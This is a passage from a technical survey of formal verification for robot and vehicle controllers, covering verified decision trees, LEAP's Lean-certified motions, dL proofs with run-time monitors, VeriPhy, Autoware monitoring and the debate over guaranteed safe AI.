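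Kresse and colleagues patch individual decisions and leave the rest of the controller unchanged. VESPA instead retrains the whole tree, so for cart-pole it accepts a new tree only if the proof covers at least as many steps as before.

Retraining with counterexamples raised the average number of steps for which the cart-pole trees were proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Retraining without them reached at least 85.2, so much of the gain came from the extra training. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs and proved no tree safe for the full 200 steps. The average reward fell from 496 to 423.

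In the mountain car task, a car has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps, compared with 46 runs without counterexamples. The reward on this task was also slightly higher with counterexamples.

König and colleagues also tested how well rewards predict safety. They chose six cart-pole policies with nearly perfect scores, and none passed verification for 200 steps. One, a decision tree made with VIPER, failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would miss such a fault more than 99.9% of the time. The tree did pass a check of the first ten steps, which is the period the original VIPER proof covered.

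### Robot programs written by language models

Language models are another way to search for programs, because they can write code in an ordinary programming language from a description of the task. In *Code as Policies*, a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, the model writes a program that calls existing functions to recognise objects and move the arm.

Later systems improve such programs by trial and error. The method in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) gives a language model images of a program's behaviour so that the model can correct failures. On two control tasks, its programs performed about as well as neural networks trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *MEMENTO* (2026) also keeps a record of rejected changes. Both methods select programs by running them, so the programs, though readable, come without a proof.

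*Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checks code written by a language model before the robot runs it. An SMT solver compares the program with a specification of the task, and a planner checks that each step is possible, for example that a drawer is unlocked before the robot opens it. If the robot doesn't know whether the drawer is locked, it first runs a short program to find out. The method raised the success rate by 46.2% over Code as Policies. But the language model also writes the specification, so a misunderstanding could affect both the specification and the program. The check also treats "open the drawer" as a single step and does not examine the arm's motion.

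### Stating every valid motion in Lean

Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, check the motion itself. In their system, published in November 2026, the language model does not write a procedure. It writes, in Lean, the conditions that any valid motion must meet. The system works in five steps:

1. Perception turns camera images into ranges, such as a cup's position to within a centimetre.
2. The language model writes the conditions. Some describe the goal, such as lifting the cup, while others describe the physics of the grip or the limits of the robot's joints. The model draws on a library of physical laws, and Lean rejects conditions that mix incompatible units.
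3. A solver searches for a motion that meets the conditions and scores well on a separate preference, such as the estimated chance of success.
4. A verifier uses interval arithmetic to check every condition for all scenes within the ranges and for small deviations from the commanded motion.
5. The robot executes exactly the commands that passed.

One condition is that the gripper must not let the cup slip. Two pads that each press with force N and have a friction coefficient μ can hold a weight of 2μN, which is 5 newtons if μ is 0.5 and N is 5 newtons. A cup with a mass between 0.32 and 0.40 kg weighs at most about 3.9 newtons, so the condition holds for every mass in the range. If the mass could be as high as 0.80 kg, the weight could reach 7.8 newtons and the verifier would not certify the grip. The solver would then have to find a firmer grip or a different motion.

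A motion that fails the check might still work, because interval arithmetic often overestimates the range of possible values. When the range is too wide for a certificate, the verifier can instead test sampled scenes and estimate the chance of success. The user decides whether the robot may act on that estimate. Lean can also produce a formal proof that a certified motion meets its conditions.

### A cup with and without water

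Fan and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to lift a transparent glass cup and keep it upright. When the cup is empty, the conditions allow the robot to grasp it by the rim, the side or the handle, but they exclude grasping the handle with horizontal jaws because that grasp could not keep the cup level.

Adding water doubles the expected mass, which is the only change to the specification. The gripper can still press hard enough to carry the weight, since its limit of 15 newtons is enough for about 1.5 kg. But the turning force on an off-centre grip also grows with the mass. A rim grasp now needs a grip 26 millimetres deep instead of 13, and a handle grasp needs 43 millimetres on a bar only 23 millimetres long. The conditions rule out both, leaving only the side grasp, which the robot used to lift the full cup. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly, without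 LEAP, it put the jaws into the water.

This demonstration was not fully verified. A human operator chose the grasps for the empty cup and set the 6-centimetre lift and the jaw openings for the full one. The verifier had not checked the lift or the jaw openings.

### Results on robots and in simulation

In the main robot trials, the robot had to put a ball into a bowl and then place the bowl on a plate. There were five runs each with a tennis ball, a baseball and a golf ball. LEAP succeeded in 5, 4 and 4 of them respectively, while GPT-6 Astra acting directly succeeded in 3, 0 and 2. The overall difference, 13 successes to 5 in 15 runs each, would rarely arise by chance. But LEAP also has its own perception tools and motion solver, so the trials do not show how much the verification contributed.

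Fan and colleagues also asked both systems to predict the outcome of 30 motions recorded under human control, half of which had succeeded. LEAP predicted all 30 correctly, while GPT-6 Astra predicted only two correctly. Random guessing would get about 15 right, so GPT-6 Astra's result suggests a systematic problem with how it handled the question and is a poor baseline.

The simulated tests were much larger:

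| Benchmark | LEAP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, 200 task instances | 61.5% with one plan, 95.0% with one replan | 48.0% for the same language model acting directly, 87.0% for the best other system tested |
| RoboDojo, 42 two-armed tasks | 73.8% | 70.2% for the next best system |
| RoboCasa365, 50 kitchen tasks | 90.1% | 85.6% for the next best system |

In LIBERO-PRO, which changes familiar scenes so that memorised motions fail, letting the robot look again and replan helped more than replacing direct control with a single LEAP plan. In RoboDojo, the robot executed only motions with a formal certificate, but it still failed in about a quarter of the episodes. These failures include episodes in which LEAP found no certified motion and did nothing, but Fan and colleagues do not say how many of these episodes there were.

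### What a certificate for one motion covers

A certified motion can fail for four reasons that Fan and colleagues list:

- **The true scene may lie outside the stated ranges.** The certificate is worthless if perception places the cup within a centimetre of a point and it is actually 3 centimetres away.
- **The robot may not follow its commands closely enough.** The check allows for small deviations but does not establish that the real ones stay that small.
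- **A condition may fail between the points that the verifier checks.** As with the grid methods that check only sampled states, the arm could hit something between two safe positions.
- **Contact may not follow the assumed laws.** Wet glass, for instance, may be more slippery than the friction value suggests.

The language model can also introduce errors, because it sets the width of the ranges and selects which conditions to include. If it omits a condition protecting a vase next to the cup, the verifier can certify a motion that knocks the vase over. If no motion passes, the model is allowed to revise the ranges and conditions, but not the goal. Fan and colleagues intend it to gather more evidence first, but the verifier cannot determine whether a narrower range reflects better evidence or only makes the certificate easier to obtain.

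The set of valid motions resembles a control envelope, but the guarantee is much narrower. LEAP certifies one fixed series of commands from one observed scene, whereas a dL proof about a feedback controller covers every later decision, including those that follow a disturbance the model allows for. If someone moves the cup while the arm is reaching for it, LEAP's certificate no longer applies, and the robot has to observe and plan again.

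A series of certified motions can also leave the robot stuck, for example holding a full cup in a valid side grasp with no reachable place to put it down. A controllable invariant excludes such states, but LEAP's conditions do so only if the language model writes that requirement into them. The proofs for VEL's and VESPA's programs do concern feedback controllers, but for machines far simpler than an arm that handles cups, and most of the proofs cover only a fixed number of steps.

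## From the proved model to the physical robot

Every proof about a hybrid program has gaps like those in LEAP's certificates. KeYmaera X proves a statement about a model, which applies to a robot only as far as the robot behaves like the model. If it does not, "all bets are off", according to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a short summary of research on running proved controllers.

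### What a safety proof takes for granted

The train from the earlier sections is travelling at 20 m/s. It accelerates at 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every two seconds. It has 262 metres left before e, and the guard requires 261.5, so it may accelerate. If the model is right, the train accelerates for two seconds, brakes, and stops half a metre short of e. The table shows the effect of getting each assumption wrong, one at a time.

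| The proof relies on | Example of a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the equations | the model leaves out a 2% downhill slope | the train overruns e by 64 metres |
| the parameter ranges | the brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of 1 | it overruns by 24 metres |
| the sensors | the measured position is 5 metres too far back | it overruns by 4.5 metres |
| the timing | the software takes 3 seconds to decide again | it overruns by 31 metres |
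| the compiled code | the program squares the speed, in millimetres per second, as a 32-bit integer | at 50 m/s the square wraps round to a negative number, and the guard permits acceleration at any distance |
| the meaning of "safe" | p is the position of an antenna 10 metres behind the front of the train | the antenna stops short of e, but the front is 9.5 metres past it |

A run-time monitor would detect the slope, the weak brakes and the delay, though possibly too late to stop the train. It would not detect the position error if the error is constant, because successive readings would still fit the equations. It also cannot detect that p refers to the wrong part of the train.

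### Keeping several models at once

An engineer who is unsure of the equations can write down several versions and keep the robot safe under all of them. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton et al. turn this idea into a learning algorithm. Each candidate model has its own dL proof and monitors. In each control cycle, the algorithm discards models inconsistent with the latest measurements, then lets the learner choose only actions that are safe in all the remaining models.

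Suppose the train's brakes might slow it at 1, 0.8 or 0.6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the train may at first accelerate only if it has more than 408.5 metres left, because the guard must keep it safe even with the weakest brakes. The train then brakes for two seconds, and its speed falls from 20 to 18.4 m/s. Only the model with 0.8 m/s² predicts this, so the algorithm drops the other two. The next time the train is travelling at 20 m/s, it needs only about 317 metres to be allowed to accelerate.

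Accelerating alone would never have revealed how strong the brakes are, so a second version of the algorithm sometimes requires an experiment, an action that is safe in all remaining models but whose predicted result differs between them. If such an action is available in every state for each wrong model, the algorithm eventually discards all the wrong models with probability 1.

The candidates come from *model updates*, which change a model and its proof script together, so the new model is also proved safe. One update adds a disturbance to the equations and tightens the guards to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and makes the robot keep clear of the whole circle. A third starts without a model and derives linear differential equations and a controller from recorded data.

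The safety theorem requires that at least one action always be safe in all remaining models and that one of the original candidate models be accurate. The second condition is the weak point, because nobody can confirm it in advance and it can stop being true. If the train's brakes overheat and fade from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s², the measurements contradict the only model left, and the algorithm never restores the one it discarded. The published algorithm permits every action when no models remain, because "safe in all remaining models" is then vacuously true. An engineer would have to add a fallback for this case.

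Fulton et al. ran two experiments in simulation. In the first, an unknown factor multiplied the acceleration in a cruise control system and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the algorithm caused no crashes, while justified speculative control, the 2018 method that uses a single model, caused 204 and earned less reward. In the second, a car had to cross an intersection and then pass a pedestrian, who either stayed on the sidewalk or stepped into the crosswalk. The algorithm restored the full set of models between the two tasks.

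The experiments included the true model among the candidates by design. They therefore show how much the method gains when its assumption holds, but not how often an engineer's list of candidates would include the true model.

### Learning the parameters within proved bounds

A finite list of models poorly suits a quantity that can take any value. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a guard that contains bounds on the unknown quantities, and the robot tightens these bounds while it runs.

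In one train example, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If θ is known only to be at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.1, a braking command of 1 m/s² gives a braking rate of at least 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 m/s², and the train needs up to 333 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements raise the lower bound on θ to 0.85 and reduce the upper bound on φ to 0.05, the guaranteed braking rate rises to 0.8 m/s² and the train needs at most 250 metres. The engineer has to prove that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one.

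The train estimates θ by comparing the accelerations it measures under two different commands. The measurements contain random noise, so the resulting bounds are correct only with a certain probability, and the safety guarantee is also probabilistic. The learner can also control how it uses the permitted risk, for example by waiting for more measurements before it updates a bound.

The method can also handle an unknown function, such as the slope along a track, if the engineer assumes a limit on how quickly the slope changes. If gravity adds 0.05 m/s² at the train's current position, and this can change by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, it adds at most 0.15 m/s² anywhere in the next 100 metres. The train can use this figure instead of assuming the steepest slope on the line. The engineer now has to be right about the form of the equation, the limit on change and the distribution of the noise.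 These are weaker assumptions than an exact slope, but a sudden dip in the track could still violate them.

### Faults that the sensors hide

Some quantities have no sensor. When wheels slip, the actual acceleration differs from the commanded one, and the software can infer the difference only from the speed. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, generate monitors that account for both slip and sensor error.

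Suppose the model lets the train's braking rate differ by up to 0.2 m/s² from the commanded 1 m/s², and each speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s. After two seconds of braking, the measured speed should have fallen by 1.4 to 2.6 m/s. Brakes that deliver only 0.7 m/s² reduce the true speed by 1.4 m/s, but the readings may show a drop of up to 1.6 m/s, so this fault can pass the check. Larger faults go unnoticed when the sensors are less precise, and the safety margin has to cover them.

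Mitsch and Platzer also show that a fallback action can always replace a forbidden command in time. If the robot's motion deviates from the model, however, they prove recovery only if the fallback action takes over at the moment the deviation begins. A robot that reads its sensors at intervals can only approximate this.

### From the proof to machine code

A monitor's formula refers to real numbers with unlimited precision, which no processor can store. Someone has to translate it into code, and that is another opportunity for mistakes. Fulton et al., for example, translated their monitors into Python by hand. VeriPhy automates the translation and proves it correct. Bohrer and colleagues describe three stages:

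1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe. ModelPlex then supplies the checks for a *sandbox*, a program that runs the monitored control cycle described earlier around the untrusted controller. A further dL proof shows that the sandbox is safe.
2. Two 32-bit integers, a lower and an upper bound, replace each real number. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown, and the program treats "unknown" as a failed check. If the train's distance lies between 261 and 263 metres and the guard asks for 261.5, the train brakes. A number too large for 32 bits becomes "infinity" instead of wrapping round, which rules out the coding error in the table above.
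3. CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code for common processors.

Together, the proofs show that the machine code keeps the system in safe states as long as the code reports no mismatch between the motion and the model. If it does report one, it leaves its control loop and switches to emergency code that has no proof.

The chain uses three provers, because KeYmaera X cannot prove properties of machine arithmetic or compilers. To connect them, Bohrer and colleagues wrote a program that rechecks KeYmaera X's proofs, and proved in Isabelle/HOL that this program accepts only true formulas, provided the arithmetic in the proof is correct. The user still has to trust the arithmetic solvers, some definitions that the researchers transferred by hand between provers, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. The untrusted controller must also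 be unable to overwrite the sandbox's memory.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the code on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 cm/s. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight at it. One of the two controllers had a deliberate fault that made it jump to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback action took over when the robot was about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it.

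The least reliable parts of this robot were outside the proof. The distance sensor could be wrong by 3 cm, and it detected only about 94% of obstacles. A safety margin allowed for the 3 cm error, but no margin helps when the sensor misses an obstacle, because the verified code then receives no signal to stop the robot. Timing also depended on unverified software. A control cycle took about 0.2 seconds, and a Python driver for the sensor used most of that time.

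### Following waypoints in a simulated car

The GoPiGo3 model assumed that the robot drove only in a straight line and could change its speed instantly. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applied VeriPhy to a vehicle that steers and takes time to accelerate. The vehicle follows lines and arcs between waypoints and may stray from the ideal path by up to a fixed tolerance, which was 1 metre in the tests.

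They proved two theorems about the model. The first is that a vehicle that obeys the guards is always within the speed limits when it reaches a waypoint. The second is that it can reach the waypoint if it is moving forward and has not passed it. The second theorem excludes a controller that is safe only because it stands still. The first proof needed 279 user interactions and the second 589. KeYmaera X filled in the other steps, about 54,000 in the first proof and 226,000 in the second. The proofs treat the tolerance, braking power and delay as symbols, so they also apply to other vehicles of the same kind.

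The tests took place in AirSim, a car simulator whose physics is more detailed than the model's. A "bang-bang" controller switched between steering hard left and hard right. Three versions of a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, tuned for different speeds, steered more sharply the further the car was off course. Amateur human drivers also drove the car for comparison. The table shows the average speed and how often the check on the car's motion failed.

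| Environment | Bang-bang | Slowest PD | Fastest PD | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, medium turns | 4.3 m/s, 37% | 6.3 m/s, 8% | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 9.9 m/s, 41% |
| Tight turns | 3.8 m/s, 19% | 4.0 m/s, 4% | 4.7 m/s, 11% | 9.7 m/s, 21% |
| Clover, wide fast curves | did not finish | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

The check on the controller's decisions failed much less often, at most 4.7% of the time. So the drivers and controllers mostly chose permitted actions, but the car did not move as the model predicts. The model's ideal arcs leave out much of what happens to a car at speed, and rough steering made the car deviate further from them. On the clover, the controllers also had trouble staying on the path.

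No run violated the safety requirement. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the PD controllers in the first two environments. In the clover environment, the check failed two thirds of the time, so the theorem does little to explain why the car stayed safe there. AirSim's measurements also included no simulated sensor errors, so the check would probably fail more often on a physical car.

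A separate planner chooses the waypoints, and the proof does not cover its choices. If the planner places a waypoint inside a wall, a car can crash even though it follows the path perfectly, obeys the speed limits and satisfies both theorems.

### The Autoware controller

In 2026, Daisuke Ishii used a slightly modified version of the same model to examine Autoware, software that runs on real vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* concerns the part that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration commands.

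Ishii proved the safety and reachability theorems again in KeYmaera X, mostly from scratch because the 2019 proofs relied on commands that the prover no longer offers. Autoware's code does not appear in these proofs. Its speed controller filters its inputs and uses past values, and the full vehicle equations contain sines and cosines, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. The proved model instead allows any curvature and acceleration that satisfy the guards. Checking whether Autoware's commands satisfy them was left to monitoring.

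The monitoring took place after the fact. Ishii set up 163 drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and ran each in two simulators: a simple one, and AWSIM, which uses a physics engine. A script then cut the logs into short stretches that each led to one waypoint, and tested every step against the model's conditions. These are the results for a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed:

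| Stretch of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| did not meet the model's starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| passed all checks and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| passed all checks but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |
| failed a check but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| failed a check and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The most encouraging result is that, among at least 1,900 stretches per simulator, none that passed the checks missed its waypoint at any tolerance Ishii tried. The reachability theorem alone does not ensure this, since it proves only that suitable accelerations exist, not that Autoware chooses them. With a tolerance of 5 centimetres, the share of stretches that passed and reached the waypoint fell to 64% and 44% in the two simulators. From such comparisons, Ishii estimates the controller's accuracy at 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s.

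The percentages leave out the drives that failed completely, which a safety engineer would most want to know about. Planning or control failures left 7 drives in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM without logs. (The conference version counted 41 failures in AWSIM, a figure Ishii attributes to a fault in running the experiments.) The cause of the remaining AWSIM failures is unclear, though they tended to involve curves with a radius of less than 5 metres.

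The script was fast enough to run during a drive, but Ishii did not use it to intervene, and the theorems do not cover collisions. The study therefore measures how well existing software fits a proved model but does not make the software safer.

### When the model answers the wrong question

All these studies relied on experts who could write a hybrid program. Language models might make that step easier, but a wrong program can look convincing. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models translate 20 difficult textbook problems about motion into hybrid games.

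One problem concerns a point that covers half its distance at speed v₀. It spends half of the remaining time at speed v₁ and the other half at v₂. The task is to find its average speed, which is

2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂).

At speeds of 10, 20 and 40, for example, the average is 15. Kabra and colleagues show a plausible hybrid game for this problem, in which the player moves the point through the three phases and wins if a proposed average is correct. The game's one error is that, after the first phase, it *sets* half the distance to whatever the point has covered instead of *testing* that the point has covered half of a given distance. The player can therefore always win by letting every phase last zero seconds, because the distance is then zero and every proposed average fits.

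Correcting this step revealed a second problem, this time in the textbook. The textbook does not mention that its answer is right only if the distance is not zero and both v₀ and v₁ + v₂ are positive. A formal model has to state such conditions, and a proof about a robot can fail or mislead if they are missing.

In the test, a language model received a description of the motion and up to four solved examples. If KeYmaera X could not parse its answer, the model had up to three chances to fix the syntax. A checker then calculated when the player wins and compared the result with the known solution. The checker also required the game to change a minimum number of variables, so that the model could not pass by writing the solution as the winning condition.

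Each language model had five attempts per problem, and the best one counted. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 on 45% and GPT-4o on 20%. GPT-4o failed on every problem without the solved examples. No model succeeded on the other six problems, but the best answers to these were too complicated for the checker and may have been correct. One of these problems involved drones that chase each other in a shrinking triangle, and another involved a boat whose launch angle should minimise its drift.

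All three models are more than a year old, and current ones would very likely do better. But a higher score would not remove the main difficulty, which is that the checker needed the right answer in advance to pick the best of five attempts. Nobody has such an answer for a new robot. Kabra and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with measurements from test runs, which can expose wrong equations but not a wrong idea of what counts as safe.

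The safety requirement can also change during operation, for instance when a robot discovers an obstacle that is not on its map. Computing a new shield at that moment may take too long. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* instead prepares in advance for a family of requirements and adapts the shield as the robot learns which one applies. This works only if the family includes a requirement that covers the new obstacle.

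### The dispute about world models

Supporters of *guaranteed safe AI* want to extend this approach from single machines to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. A hybrid program, a safety formula and KeYmaera X together form a small example of this combination.

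Their case is strongest when compared with the alternatives. Testing also depends on a model, because a test shows what happened in one situation, and predicting what will happen in another requires an assumption. Mitsch and Platzer argue that without a model of a software-controlled machine, neither tests nor proofs support any prediction beyond the cases tried. A proof at least requires engineers to write down their assumptions, and a monitor can then check many of them during operation. The Autoware study supports this view, since its checks identified the stretches of driving in which the proved model did not apply, and the vehicle reached its waypoint in all the others.

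Critics accept that such proofs are valid but doubt that they establish much about the physical world. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof gives strong guarantees about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model physically. In an open environment, nobody can list everything that matters. The pedestrian in the experiment by Fulton et al. either stays on the sidewalk or steps into the crosswalk, whereas a real one may turn back, drop a bag or chase a dog. A monitor can detect that none of the models fits, but by then the car may be too close to stop.

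The results from AirSim also support the critics. The car's motion departed from the model two thirds of the time on the fast track, even though there was no traffic, the sensors were perfect, and experts had chosen the model for this type of vehicle.

A model can assume limits on what people are able to do instead of predicting what they will do. Robust control takes this approach, which works for a train because little else can get onto the track. On a street, it quickly becomes too restrictive. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² takes two seconds to stop, and a person who can run at 5 m/s covers 10 metres in that time. To rule out every collision, the car could not drive at this speed past anyone within about 10 metres of its path, which rules out this speed on most city streets. Narrower assumptions, such as that people on the sidewalk usually stay there, would allow it,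 but they are predictions about behaviour and will sometimes be wrong.

The answer therefore seems to depend on the place as much as on the method. On a railway or in a factory where operators control what can enter the robot's surroundings, engineers can measure most of what the proof assumes. For homes and streets, the critics have the stronger argument so far. A physical robot that worked among people for months, completed its tasks and rarely failed the check on its motion would be evidence against them. The GoPiGo3 test falls far short of this, since the robot drove in a straight line towards a single obstacle at walking pace or less.
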